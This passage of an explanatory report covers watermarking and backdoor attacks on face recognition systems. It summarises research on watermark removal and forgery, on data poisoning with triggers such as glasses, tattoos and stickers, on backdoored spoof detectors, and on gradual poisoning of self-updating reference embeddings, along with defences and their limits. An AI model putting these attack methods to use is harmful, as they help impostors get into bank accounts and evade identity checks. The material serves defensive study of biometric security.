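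Newer designs either tie the mark to the model's normal behaviour or simulate theft while embedding the mark. *T2S* (2026) does the latter. In its own tests, copies made using only the original model's top label for each image, and images from other sources, still matched more than 97 per cent of the triggers on CIFAR-10 and 68 per cent on CIFAR-100. Even the lower figure would be overwhelming evidence of copying if an innocent model matched about 1 per cent.

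A low match rate is harder to interpret. *MEA-Defender* (2024) reports that an earlier method kept only 26.95 per cent of its triggers on a CIFAR task and describes this as too weak to prove ownership. With 100 independent triggers and ten classes, 27 matches would happen by chance only about once in 800,000 tests. But triggers that share a target label are not independent, so the owner couldn't rely on that figure.

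Face models can also be copied this way. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), attackers copied a model that recognised 40 people. They could then reconstruct pictures of all 40 with about a twentieth of the queries needed to attack the service directly. Theft can therefore harm the people in the training data as well as the model's owner. In *Sample Correlation for Fingerprinting Deep Face Recognition* (2024), copies trained only on output labels kept up to 95 per cent of the original model's accuracy, but the task was to recognise emotions, not people.

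A model behind a bank login is hard to copy because the login gives only yes-or-no answers and limits attempts. By comparison, the tests in *Class-feature Watermark* (2025) allowed 25,000 queries to copy a CIFAR-10 model. A service that returns whole embeddings reveals far more per query. In *SSLGuard*, Cong, He and Zhang (2022) found that models that return embeddings were highly vulnerable to theft. They also proposed a watermark and reported that it survived copying, pruning and fine-tuning.

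The closest biometric test of a trigger-based mark is in *CBW* (2025), which marks a speaker-verification dataset so that its owner can later check whether somebody trained a model on it without permission. A bank's face model would need its own test, using customers the model has not seen and whatever match threshold the thief chooses.

### Rival marks and false accusations

A thief may leave the owner's mark in place and add another. In early tests by Uchida and colleagues, adding a second 256-bit string flipped between 0.4 and 30.9 per cent of the original bits, depending on the layer. Even in the worst case, about 177 of the 256 original bits were still correct, and an unrelated model would match that many by chance less than once in a billion tries. Both the owner and the thief could therefore prove that their own mark was in the model.

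Dated records can settle such a dispute. Adi and colleagues have the owner publish a cryptographic commitment to the triggers, which hides them from everyone else and prevents the owner from changing them later. A thief who first sees the model after that can't produce an earlier date. The owner may also be able to show a version of the model without the thief's mark. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that if a thief works backwards to fabricate an "original", the real owner's mark would still be detectable in it.

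Copying may also destroy a counterfeit mark. *DeepTracer* (2025) describes a test in which an attacker used a fifth of the training data to plant a counterfeit mark and the rest to copy the model. The owner's mark matched at least 95 per cent of its triggers in each of three copies. The counterfeit matched 11, 10 and 1 per cent, about the rates expected by chance with 10, 10 and 100 classes.

A dishonest accuser can get around date checks by preparing evidence in advance. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (2023) describes accusers who register their evidence first and then use it against a model that somebody else trained independently. They look for inputs that many models get wrong in the same way, much as an adversarial pattern can transfer from one face model to another. Fingerprinting identifies a model by its natural answers instead of an added mark, and *FIT-Print*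 (2025) found existing fingerprinting methods vulnerable to such claims.

The accuser has secretly chosen triggers with a high *p* but asks the court to use a low *p* in the formula. A judge should therefore run the claimed triggers on several unrelated models for the same task. If those models also give the supposedly secret answers, the matches are not evidence of theft. Having a neutral party choose the random labels before training would be safer still.

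### When the watermark is a backdoor

Adi and colleagues openly describe their watermark as a backdoor planted by the owner instead of an attacker. *Forging the Unforgeable* (2024) defines the equivalent mark for datasets in the same terms. The owner adds a trigger to some training pictures and changes their labels, as an attacker would, and later checks the suspect model for the expected backdoor behaviour.

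A security scan can therefore flag a legitimate watermark, and a tool that removes hostile backdoors may remove the mark too. Lukas and colleagues included several backdoor-removal tools among their attacks for this reason. A buyer who cleans every model as a precaution may accidentally destroy the vendor's proof of ownership. If the vendor forbids cleaning, the buyer has to trust that any hidden behaviour is harmless.

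Disclosure helps only partly. If the vendor reveals the triggers, a dishonest customer can train the model to forget them. Adi and colleagues suggest embedding several sets and revealing a different one at each check, or using a cryptographic proof that keeps the triggers secret. Even a perfect proof shows only that the vendor planted the behaviour on purpose, not that the behaviour is harmless. A dishonest vendor could register a hostile trigger as a watermark.

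The risk depends on the trigger. A hundred fixed abstract pictures with unrelated labels would be little use to an attacker at a bank login, because the software would probably find no face in them. A pattern that works on any picture is much more dangerous, since someone who learned it might wear it in front of the camera. Training the model to match chosen pairs of different people's faces would make ownership easy to test through the login, but it would also deliberately create false matches.

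A buyer could ask that the triggers be pictures the face detector rejects, and that an independent laboratory inspect them under a confidentiality agreement. The laboratory could then check whether the scan finds any hidden behaviour besides the declared mark, although no scan is guaranteed to find everything. A bit string in the weights avoids the conflict because it adds no secret response, but reading it requires access to the stolen file. A fingerprint also avoids the conflict, since it leaves the model unchanged, but it needs protection against false claims.

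## Watermarks in face images

Unlike model watermarks, which protect the recognition model, image watermarks are placed in the pictures it receives. An organisation that marks its own enrolment photos can later check whether somebody has swapped the face in one of them. In their developers' tests, such marks usually survive compression but fail after a face swap. They do little against deepfakes at a bank login, because a fraudster can choose a generator that adds no mark. Researchers have also shown that attackers can use generative models to remove many invisible marks.

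### What each kind of mark can prove

A camera or a passport office can watermark a photo at capture so that later editing can be detected. The provider of an image generator can watermark every picture it produces so that others can recognise the picture as synthetic. Software can also attach metadata, a digitally signed record of the file's origin and edits. This record is stored in the file alongside the picture, while a watermark is part of the pixels. The best-known standard for this metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group.

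| | Mark added at capture | Generator's mark | Signed metadata (C2PA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A valid one is evidence that | Someone with the key marked the photo, and nobody has swapped the face since | The picture went through that provider's generator | The signer vouched for this record, and nobody has changed it since |
| It does not prove that | The face was genuine at capture | The person shown is invented | The signer's statement is true |
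| If it is missing or unreadable | Somebody edited or heavily processed the photo, or never marked it | The photo is real, another generator made it, or somebody removed the mark | Somebody removed the record, perhaps by accident, or never added one |

The absence of a mark is weak evidence about an image's origin, whatever type of mark is used, and it is weakest for metadata. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) note in *SynthID-Image*, an account of Google's watermarking system, that metadata is often lost by accident and that anyone can remove it.

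Watermarks usually survive a change of file format or the loss of the metadata. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) describes how an image's watermark and metadata can therefore contradict each other. For example, a picture might have a generator's mark in its pixels but a validly signed record that doesn't mention AI. A service that checks only the signature would miss the contradiction.

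### How FaceSigns tells compression from a face swap

A semi-fragile watermark is meant to survive harmless edits but break when somebody changes the face. It must survive compression to be useful for most photos, because phones and websites routinely compress them. *FaceSigns* (Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues, 2022) describes an early design based on neural networks, in which an encoder hides 128 secret bits in a photo of 256 by 256 pixels and a decoder reads them back.

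During training, the software makes two altered copies of each marked photo. One gets a harmless edit, such as compression, blur or a small rotation. In the other, the software removes most of the mark from the eyes, nose and lips. This imitates a face swap without tying the method to any particular deepfake tool. If *s* is the original bit string, training reduces

$$\text{error}(s,\; s_{\text{harmless}}) \;-\; \text{error}(s,\; s_{\text{swap}})$$

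where the other two strings are what the decoder reads from the two copies. The minus sign rewards the decoder for failing on the second copy. Further terms keep the marked photo looking like the original.

On 1,000 test photos of celebrities, the decoder recovered 98 per cent of the watermark's bits after strong compression and 97 to 99 per cent after Instagram-style filters. After three kinds of face swap, it recovered 65, 52 and 32 per cent, where guessing would recover 50 per cent. A randomly chosen photo with harmless edits had more correct bits than a randomly chosen face-swapped one 99.6 per cent of the time.

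The fragility comes from the training. When Neekhara and colleagues left copies with damaged marks out of the training, the decoder still recovered 97 per cent of the bits after the SimSwap face swap, so the fake would have passed as authentic.

### A successor and a less favourable retest

*DeepForgeSeal* (Fernando, Fookes and Sridharan, 2025) replaces the fixed list of training edits with a second network that learns which combinations of edits break the mark. The watermarking network learns to withstand the harmless combinations. The mark goes into the picture's CLIP features, a list of numbers that a widely used network computes to represent the picture's content. Changing the face changes those numbers more than compression does.

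They also retested FaceSigns. The table gives the share of bits recovered, which should be high for the harmless edits and low for the others.

| Edit | FaceSigns, original test | FaceSigns, retest | DeepForgeSeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 98% | 87% | 100% |
| Colour changes | 97–99% | 91% | 99% |
| Cropping | Not tested | 72% | 98% |
| Added noise | Not tested | 73% | 98% |
| Face swap with SimSwap | 65% | 52% | 24% |
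| Other face manipulations | 32–52% | 49–62% | 6–11% |

A recovery rate of 6 per cent means that the decoder read 94 per cent of the bits the wrong way round, so the mark is still there. Training that rewards errors can produce this result. It might help to detect tampering, because an unmarked photo should give about 50 per cent, and a much lower rate would suggest that somebody had altered a marked one.

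In a separate test with six tools that swap, alter or anonymise faces, DeepForgeSeal classified 92 to 99 per cent of pictures correctly, depending on the tool. FaceSigns scored 80 to 96 per cent, and one of the best detectors that work without watermarks scored 79 to 92 per cent.

DeepForgeSeal reports these results for its own method, and they need independent confirmation. It describes a decoder that rebuilds the whole photo from its CLIP features, with training that never compares the pixels with the original. Yet the reported quality score implies that the average pixel changes by only about one brightness level out of 255, which would be remarkably accurate for a picture rebuilt from a summary of its content.

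### Finding the altered part of a face

*High-Fidelity Face Content Recovery via Tamper-Resilient Versatile Watermarking* (2026) describes a watermark that lets an investigator find which part of a photo was edited. The watermark covers the whole picture and no longer decodes in the edited areas. It also contains a compact code from which software can reconstruct the original face. The reconstruction may look right but lack details that a recognition model needs, so it should be tested before it replaces an enrolment photo.

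Wu, Wang and Guo (2026), in *All in One*, use a robust mark instead. It stores the positions of 68 points on the original face, such as the corners of the eyes and mouth. The checker reads these positions from the mark, finds the same points in the picture as it now looks, and calculates the average distance between them:

$$\frac{1}{68}\sum_{i=1}^{68}\|\hat{p}_i - p_i\|$$

Suppose an edit moves the 20 points of the mouth by 3 per cent of the picture's width and leaves the rest in place. The average movement is only 0.9 per cent over the whole face but 3 per cent over the mouth, which shows where the edit is. The method should work less well on a swap that keeps the original face's geometry. Face-swapping tools take the pose and structure from the original picture, so the points may move very little.

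The mark also contains a 16-bit identifier for tracing the source. Wu and colleagues derive this identifier from the file name. Sixteen bits allow only 65,536 values, so a set of about 300 pictures has an even chance of containing two with the same identifier, and a passport office would need a much longer one.

### How many bits must match

Compression can flip a few bits of a genuine mark, so a checker accepts a picture if enough bits match. Suppose the mark has 48 bits and the checker requires at least 41. If each bit of an unmarked picture has an independent 50 per cent chance of matching, the probability that the picture passes is

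$$\frac{1}{2^{48}}\sum_{i=41}^{48}\binom{48}{i} = \frac{87{,}825{,}941}{281{,}474{,}976{,}710{,}656} \approx 3.1 \times 10^{-7}$$

or about 3 in 10 million. The next table compares this threshold with three others. For the marked photos, it assumes that each bit independently survives at the rate measured in the FaceSigns retest: 87 per cent for compression and 62 per cent for FaceDancer, the face swap that damaged the mark least.

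| Matches required out of 48 | Unmarked photo passes | Face-swapped photo passes | Compressed genuine photo passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1 in 68 | 31% | Almost always |
| 36 | 1 in 2,800 | 4% | 99% |
| 41 | 1 in 3.2 million | 0.03% | 72% |
| 44 | 1 in 1.3 billion | Under 0.001% | 24% |

At 41 matches, the checker would reject more than a quarter of genuine photos. A threshold of 36 looks better here, unless one face swap in 25 is too many to let through. A longer mark makes this trade-off less severe. With 128 bits and a threshold of 96, over 99.9 per cent of compressed photos would pass, along with about 0.1 per cent of swapped ones and fewer than one unmarked photo in 100 million.

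False matches become more likely when a provider wants to know which user made a picture. *The Stable Signature* (2023) describes a method that builds a watermark into an image generator, then counts matching bits both to detect the generator's pictures and to identify the user. If a million users each have their own 48-bit string and a match requires at least 41 of the 48 bits to agree, an unmarked picture has about a 27 per cent chance of matching somebody's string.

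Real bits may not behave like fair coins either. Gowal and colleagues therefore avoid the formula and compare a picture's detection score with the scores of known unmarked pictures. If *n* is the number of those pictures, the estimated chance of a false alarm is

$$\frac{1 + \text{number of unmarked pictures scoring at least as high}}{n+1}$$

The result can't be lower than 1/(*n* + 1). To support a claim of 3 in 10 million this way, a developer would need more than 3 million unmarked pictures.

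### Marks from image generators

SynthID-Image, Google's system, adds a watermark after a generator has finished a picture, so it works with any generator. By October 2025, Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames. In Google's tests of a version for outside partners, the detector found 99.98 per cent of marked pictures after 30 common types of edit, with a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent. The best of the other published methods found 91 per cent. With every edit at its harshest setting, Google's detector still found 99.7 per cent. The tests used general photos and everyday edits rather than deliberate attacks.

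A false positive rate of 0.1 per cent may still be too high for automatic rejection. At the bank from the earlier example, with 100 attacks in 100,000 sessions, the detector would flag about 100 genuine customers. If ten of the attackers used a generator with this watermark, the detector would flag those ten as well.

### Removing and forging marks

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, studied attacks that add random noise to a marked picture and let a generative model reconstruct a clean one. They proved a limit for every possible detector, including ones that nobody has invented yet. If a detector wrongly flags a share ε of unmarked pictures, it must miss at least this share of the attacked ones:

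$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(1-\varepsilon) - \frac{L\Delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here Δ is the total change the mark makes to the picture, and σ is the strength of the noise. *L* describes how much the mark grows or shrinks when the attacker converts the picture into the form to which noise is added, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If *L*Δ/σ is 1 and the detector is allowed to flag 1 per cent of unmarked pictures, it must miss at least 91 per cent of the marked ones. A fainter mark has a smaller Δ, so less noise removes it.

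The guarantee can require heavy noise, because Δ is the change over the whole picture while σ applies to each number in it. How good the result looks depends on the generative model. In experiments with 500 photos and 500 generated pictures, the attacks removed more than 99 per cent of the marks from three of four schemes while largely preserving picture quality. Marks from the fourth scheme, StegaStamp, were harder to remove, but they visibly degrade the pictures.

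DeepForgeSeal seems to be an exception. Its mark changes the pixels very little, yet Fernando and colleagues report that 98 to 99 per cent of its bits survived two published attacks. This doesn't contradict the proof, since those attacks may have used too little noise and a stronger one might remove the mark.

The proof does not cover semantic watermarks, which change the content of a generated picture instead of making faint changes to its pixels. One of these, Tree-Ring, withstood the attacks. Zhao and colleagues measured picture quality but did not measure whether a recognition model would still match a face after the attack. An attacker who wants to pass as a particular victim needs the reconstruction to preserve that person's features, which is a harder task.

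Attacks have improved since. The winner of a 2024 removal competition stripped several kinds of watermark while keeping the images visually convincing, according to *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*. In a test on 20 generated images, *MarkNull* (2026) found that Google's deployed SynthID watermark withstood one attack but failed against stronger ones. Google's developers consider perfect security impossible and aim to make attacks too expensive to carry out on a large scale.

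A forger instead puts a valid mark on a picture that should not have one. A forged generator mark makes a genuine photo look synthetic, which could get an honest customer rejected. A forged capture mark is more dangerous for a bank, because it makes a fake face look certified. A mark that resists removal may still be possible to forge. *Optimization-Free Universal Watermark Forgery with Regenerative Diffusion Models* (2025) studies how attackers could copy marks onto other pictures, including celebrity faces, and Tree-Ring is one of its two targets.

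Designers can make a watermark harder to copy onto another picture by making it depend on the content of the original. When Neekhara and colleagues transferred the faint changes that carry the mark from 100 marked photos to 100 others, the decoder recovered only 17.6 per cent of the bits. Google also trains its marks to depend on the content. It suggests keeping a database of generated pictures as well, so that a forgery would need both a valid mark and a matching entry.

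### Enrolment photos and images in transit

Watermarks are most useful to a face recognition system when the same organisation, or a trusted partner, adds and checks them. *Fragile Watermarking for Image Certification Using Deep Steganographic Embedding* (2025) proposes marking passport photos at capture. The mark should reveal later changes, including morphing, which blends two people's faces so that both can match the photo. But if an applicant hands in a photo that is already a morph, the passport office will certify the morph. The office therefore has to take the photo itself or check it before adding the mark.

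A digital signature gives stronger protection than a semi-fragile watermark if the file never changes. A bank can usually keep the file unchanged when it stores enrolment photos or when its own app sends pictures to its server. A semi-fragile watermark is worth considering when somebody has to compress or resize the photo along the way, because that would invalidate a signature.

A face image can carry a valid watermark and still fail recognition. *A Valid Watermark Is Not a Valid Identity* (2026) reports experiments in which an attacker alters a marked image, without visibly replacing the face, so that the mark remains readable but the recognition model no longer matches the face to its enrolment record. The attacker has full access to the recognition model but not to the watermarking system. The experiments do not establish whether the attack works on other recognition models.

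These marks have this weakness because they must tolerate the small pixel changes that compression makes, and an adversarial change can be just as small. The attack causes a failed match, so it would help someone evade recognition but not log in as a victim. An operator who relies on marked photos should still sign the files wherever possible.

The mark can also affect matching. *Hide and Seek* (2024) tested two versions of the open-source recognition model AdaFace and one commercial system, and found that performance fell more on synthetic faces than on real ones. A bank can avoid the problem by computing the reference embedding before it marks the stored photo. A border gate has only the marked passport photo, so the passport authority should measure the false non-match rate (FNMR) between marked photos and unmarked live pictures before it starts marking photos.

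### Why an unmarked deepfake gets through

A fraudster who makes a deepfake on their own computer can choose a generator that adds no watermark or switch the watermark off. The bank's detector then finds no watermark, as with a genuine selfie. Scanning for known generators' watermarks may still catch careless attackers who use a mainstream service.

A missing mark would be suspicious only if the bank required a capture mark on every login picture. Each customer's phone would then need to add the mark inside the camera, before an attacker could inject a false video. If the banking app added the mark later, it would mark the injected video too. The bank would still need presentation attack detection (PAD) against masks and screens.

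### Marking duties under the EU AI Act

The transparency duties for generative AI in Article 50 of the EU AI Act have applied since 2 August 2026. The law distinguishes between providers, who supply an AI system, and deployers, who use it.

| Duty | Who must comply | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | Provider | 2 December 2026 |
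| The same marks, for systems released since then | Provider | Release of the system |
| Disclosure of deepfakes | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |

The later date comes from the Digital Omnibus, a law that amended the Act in July 2026. The law firm Sidley explains that marking is the only transparency duty in Article 50 that the Omnibus delays. Tools that only assist with editing are exempt from marking, according to the trade publication Net Influencer, and satirical or artistic deepfakes need only a lighter form of disclosure. The European Commission has also published a Code of Practice with steps for marking and labelling, but it is voluntary, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

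Breaches can cost up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the business federation FEDIL. The fines give large providers a strong reason to mark their output, so banks may see more marked pictures after 2 December. They will do little to deter a criminal who already hides their identity, and they won't add marks to pictures made with older generators that people have already downloaded.

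## Backdoors planted through training data

In data poisoning, an attacker slips altered examples into a model's training data. In a 2017 experiment, 57 altered pictures among about 600,000 were enough to make a face classifier mistake people wearing a certain pair of glasses for one chosen person about 90 per cent of the time. Backdoors in embedding models are harder to exploit and may require an accomplice, but work from 2025 and 2026 shows that they are possible, and that attackers can poison the spoof detector too. Most defences that search for poison or triggers did badly when the trigger was a real object such as sunglasses. Voting among models trained on separate parts of the data comes with a mathematical guarantee, but only against small amounts of poison.

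### How a pair of glasses comes to stand for a person

Suppose an attacker wants a face classifier to recognise anyone in a certain pair of glasses as Ben. The poisoned pictures show various people wearing the glasses, all with the label "Ben". Training then looks for network settings θ that solve

$$\min_\theta \;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{loss}\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)\;+\;\sum_{j=1}^{m}\text{loss}\big(f_\theta(x'_j),\,\text{Ben}\big)$$

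The first sum covers the *n* ordinary pictures, and the second covers the *m* poisoned ones. The training software treats both alike. The people in the poisoned pictures have little in common except the glasses, so the easiest way for the network to reduce the second sum is to treat the glasses as very strong evidence for Ben. The network still reduces the first sum by identifying people correctly in ordinary pictures.

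In an invented example, the network gives a photo of Anna a score of 6 for Anna and 1 for Ben, which means a 99 per cent probability for Anna. If the glasses add 8 points to Ben's score, it rises to 9, and the probability for Ben becomes 95 per cent. Accuracy tests on photos without the glasses look normal because Ben's score doesn't get the extra 8 points.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, tested backdoor attacks on about 600,000 video frames of 1,283 people. Their attacker did not know the model or the rest of the training data. They counted an attack as successful only if the model was more than 85 per cent confident in the wrong name. The table gives results for a network they trained from scratch.

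| Trigger | Poisoned pictures | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One particular photo, with slight variations | 5 | 100% |
| A random pattern over the whole picture | 115 | 97% |
| Medium-sized glasses, added digitally | 57 | About 90% |
| Large black-framed glasses, barely visible in the training pictures | 57 | 7% |
| Any of the tested glasses, barely visible in the training pictures | 577 | Over 90% |

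The network correctly identified 97.8 per cent of ordinary test pictures when trained on clean data, and between 97.5 and 98 per cent with the glasses backdoors. Other glasses never set off the backdoor, so a tester who tried a few random pairs would have found nothing. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) reproduced the sunglasses attack, which succeeded 100 per cent of the time while the network kept an accuracy of 97.8 per cent on ordinary pictures.

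Fifty-seven poisoned pictures, about one in 10,500 of the whole dataset, may have been enough because they all carried the same person's name. Each person had about 470 pictures on average, so the poison would make up about a ninth of the pictures with a typical target's name.

An attacker does not always need false labels. *Wicked Oddities*, a 2025 conference paper, studies attackers who supply only pictures of the target and label them correctly. A reviewer who only checks that each name matches the face would accept these pictures.

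### Sunglasses, tattoos and earrings

Chen and colleagues also photographed five people in real glasses from five angles. They tested each person on a model trained on pictures of the other four in the glasses but none of that person. With sunglasses and 40 poisoned pictures, the attack worked on every photo of two volunteers. For the other three, it failed on some photos even with 200 poisoned pictures. Reading glasses were less reliable, although with 80 poisoned pictures the attack worked on at least a fifth of each volunteer's photos.

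In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) ran a larger test with ten volunteers and seven everyday objects. They retrained the last layers of three face recognition networks on data that was one-quarter poisoned. Stickers, sunglasses, white tape, a bandana and two temporary tattoos triggered the backdoor 81 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the object and the network, and earrings did so 58 to 85 per cent of the time.

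The networks relied mainly on the middle of the face, which explains the weaker result for earrings. When Wenger and colleagues digitally moved the earrings onto the face, the attack's success rate on one network rose from 69 to 99 per cent. Moving sunglasses off the face lowered the success rate from 99 to 81 per cent.

The six objects that worked had little effect on ordinary accuracy in one network, which stayed at 98 per cent or above. On the other two, stickers lowered accuracy from 99 or 100 per cent to 90. Wenger and colleagues describe the effect of all six objects as negligible, but a careful developer should notice a drop that large.

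The clean part of this training set held only about 430 pictures, so a quarter of the total means roughly 140 poisoned ones. That number is not far from what Chen and colleagues needed, even though it is a much larger share of the training data. The percentage alone is therefore a poor guide to how much poison a large dataset could tolerate.

In a harder test, the attacker supplied pictures of only 10 of the 75 people in the dataset, and the target was one of the other 65. The attack still succeeded at least 97 per cent of the time with each of four objects, 85 per cent with stickers and 68 per cent with tape.

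An object used as a trigger looks slightly different in each image. *Trembling triggers*, a 2020 study of face recognition backdoors, points out that earlier evaluations used identical triggers in training and testing, while the practical risk depends on how a model responds to approximate ones. *FaceHack* (2020) used facial expressions and photo-app filters as triggers instead of objects, and a guard looking for unusual accessories would not notice them.

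### Models that meet new faces

In these experiments, the target was always someone in the training data. A bank's embedding model discards the training labels and compares the faces of customers it was not trained on. A backdoor that makes the model mistake anyone wearing certain glasses for the target would therefore not give an attacker access to an account unless the target is also a customer.

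An attacker who poisons a public dataset often can't know which customers will use the networks trained on it. According to *SoK: Anti-Facial Recognition Technology* (2021), many companies and government agencies buy or license a trained network and add only their own database of known faces. *DiffMI* (2025) describes embeddings as the usual approach in commercial services too, including those of Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

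Voth, Dane and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems*, tried to apply the older attacks to open-set face recognition. The resulting models made so many errors on ordinary faces that Voth and colleagues thought it unlikely anyone would use them, and the backdoors were weak. They then designed a training penalty that favours normal behaviour without the trigger and false matches with it. This worked much better, but it requires an attacker to control the training itself, not just some of the data.

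Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2026) report in *SoK: On the Survivability of Backdoor Attacks on Unconstrained Face Recognition Systems* that poisoned data alone can be enough to plant a backdoor. In their main scenario, the attacker has an accomplice who enrols while wearing the trigger. The poisoned model places everyone who wears the trigger in the same region of the embedding space, so the attacker can later wear the same object to match the accomplice.

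In the three-number example, the accomplice's bare face might give (2, 2, −1) and the attacker's (−1, 2, 2), which have a similarity of 0. If the trigger moves them to (1, 2, 2) and (2, 1, 2), the similarity rises to 8/9, or about 0.89. This is above the bank's threshold of 0.6, so the system matches the two faces.

The difference from Voth and colleagues' result may come from how each team trained its models. In either case, the attacker needs an accomplice, which limits the possible gains. An attacker gains little by getting into the accomplice's own bank account, but an employee could let outsiders into an office, and several people could travel under one identity. An organisation that takes its own enrolment photos can make the attack harder by asking people to remove glasses, hats and stickers.

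A "master face" backdoor would need no accomplice, because one triggered face would match many customers. Le Roux and colleagues also tested this and confirmed its limitations. Voice recognition has the same problem with unseen people. *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition* (2025) describes attacks on it that use up to 25 triggers, hoping that one is close enough to the victim, and calls 25 attempts unrealistic. NIST's limits on failed logins would slow such an attacker but not stop them. In a system with good spoof detection, the required delays could add as little as seven and a half minutes to 25 attempts.

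### One poisoned component among several

A face recognition system contains several networks. Le Roux and colleagues combined face detectors, spoof detectors and recognition models into 20 complete systems and tried 15 attack scenarios. They conclude that a backdoor in a single model can compromise the whole system, and that the recognition model is not always the best target.

In one attack, the trigger makes the face detector misplace the eyes, nose and mouth. The software then aligns the face wrongly, so the recognition model receives a distorted picture. A buyer who examines only the recognition model would find nothing wrong with it. The study covers impersonation, so it doesn't show how well such backdoors would help someone avoid a watchlist.

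With a backdoor in the spoof detector, an attacker needs no accomplice. The attacker holds up a photo of the victim, the poisoned detector accepts it as live, and an unpoisoned recognition model correctly matches it to the victim.

In *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods*, Iwamatsu, Ito and Aoki (2025) tried to make a detector accept one chosen fake. They hid features of that fake in pictures of live faces, which kept their correct label and looked almost unchanged. The table shows their method's results on two public datasets. The average error is the mean of APCER and BPCER, and the success rate is the share of tests in which the detector accepted the chosen fake as live.

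| Dataset and detector | Poisoning rate | Average error before | Average error after | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiW, STDN | 50% | 12.7% | 19.1% | 100% |
| SiW, PatchNet | 60% | 2.6% | 2.0% | 100% |
| OULU-NPU, PatchNet | 80% | 8.4% | 8.0% | 43% |

The second row is the most worrying because the detector's ordinary results improved slightly. In the first row, the average error rose by half, although Iwamatsu and colleagues describe it as almost unchanged. All three attacks needed far more poisoned data than the glasses attacks on recognition models. Someone who can replace half of a training set practically controls it, so these results only weakly support the claim that the threat is realistic. The tests also used stored images of the fake. It would look slightly different through a new camera and might not trigger the backdoor.

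If such a backdoor did work, a laboratory would be very unlikely to find it with a spoof test, because the laboratory uses its own fakes and the detector would reject those as usual.

### References that update themselves

Some systems adjust a customer's reference embedding after successful logins, so that it keeps up with ageing or a new beard. An attacker can exploit this without access to the training data. In *Biometric Backdoors*, Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic (2019) studied attackers who present a series of altered faces that lie between the victim's and their own. Each face that the system accepts moves the reference slightly closer to the attacker's face.

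The bank's threshold of 0.6 corresponds to an angle of 53 degrees. Suppose the attacker's face lies 90 degrees from the victim's, and every accepted login moves the reference a fifth of the way towards the new picture. If each altered face only just passes, the reference moves by 10.6 degrees at a time. After four logins it has moved 42.5 degrees and is 47.5 degrees from the attacker, who can now log in without a disguise. The victim is still within the threshold, so they can still log in and notice nothing.

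Lovisotto and colleagues found that attackers who knew the recognition network succeeded in over 70 per cent of cases with fewer than ten attempts to poison the reference. Attackers who had to prepare the faces on a substitute model succeeded in about 15 per cent.

Lovisotto and colleagues also propose a defence based on the direction of the updates. Ordinary changes in a face push the reference in varying directions, while an attacker keeps pushing it towards one point. Their detector caught over 99 per cent of attacks after two poisoned updates. When it was set to miss attacks and raise false alarms at equal rates, both rates were between 7 and 14 per cent, so it would also flag many genuine changes.

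A simpler rule is to update the reference only with pictures within, say, 30 degrees of the original enrolment photo. In the example, the reference could then never move more than 30 degrees, and the attacker would always be at least 60 degrees away. Customers whose faces change by more than 30 degrees would have to enrol again.

### Filtering the training data

Poisoned examples can be hard to find by looking for ones that stand out. Chen and colleagues considered counting the pictures of each person, but the counts already varied so much that some extra pictures would not be noticeable. They then removed the 5 per cent of pictures that differed most from the average picture. Such a filter discards about 30,000 pictures from a dataset of 600,000, but it removed none of the poisoned ones.

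Better filters compare the network's internal responses instead of the pixels. The method called Spectral Signatures takes all the pictures with one label and finds the direction *v* in which their internal responses *h* vary most. It then gives each picture the score

$$\big((h_i-\bar h)\cdot v\big)^2$$

where the bar marks the average. If poisoned and clean pictures form two separate groups, the poisoned ones should get high scores. Activation Clustering looks for the two groups directly.

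Wenger and colleagues tested both filters, along with two defences of other kinds, on their models with physical triggers. The table gives the share of poisoned models in which Neural Cleanse found a backdoor, and the share of poisoned pictures that the other three defences caught.

| Trigger | Spectral Signatures | Activation Clustering | Neural Cleanse | STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers | 44% | 43% | 60% | 34% |
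| Sunglasses | 41% | 47% | 10% | 41% |
| Tattoo, outline | 43% | 54% | 0% | 11% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 44% | 48% | 0% | 21% |
| White tape | 41% | 41% | 30% | 39% |
| Bandana | 45% | 42% | 0% | 39% |

Activation Clustering also flagged 58 to 74 per cent of the clean pictures, so it was more likely to discard a clean picture than a poisoned one. Both filters depend on a trigger activating different parts of the network from an ordinary face. Real glasses and bandanas apparently resemble things the network has already learned, and the groups of clean and poisoned pictures overlap.

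When Wenger and colleagues deleted the pictures that Spectral Signatures had flagged, which included nearly half of the poison, and trained again, the attack's success rate fell by less than 2 per cent. If poison makes up 25 per cent of the data and a filter removes 44 per cent of the poison but no clean pictures, about 16 per cent of the remaining data is still poison. In these experiments, 15 to 25 per cent was enough for a backdoor.

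Nobody had designed these objects to evade the filters. In *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) bypassed filters of this kind by changing only the training data, so that the model's internal responses to poisoned and clean pictures overlapped. They tested general image classifiers, but the results on faces give little reason to expect the filters to do better in face recognition.

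Developers can also start from a network trained on trusted data and retrain only its last layer. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, an attacker who used barely visible sunglasses then needed about ten times as many poisoned pictures. But an attacker who used a random pattern needed only 11 poisoned pictures to succeed almost every time, and attacks with real glasses were no harder than before.

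### Reconstructing the trigger from the model

A buyer who has no access to the training data can search the finished model. For each identity *t*, the search looks for a small pattern *v* that makes the model recognise everybody as *t*:

$$\min_v\;\underset{x}{\text{average}}\;\text{loss}\big(f(x+v),\,t\big)+\lambda\,\|v\|_1$$

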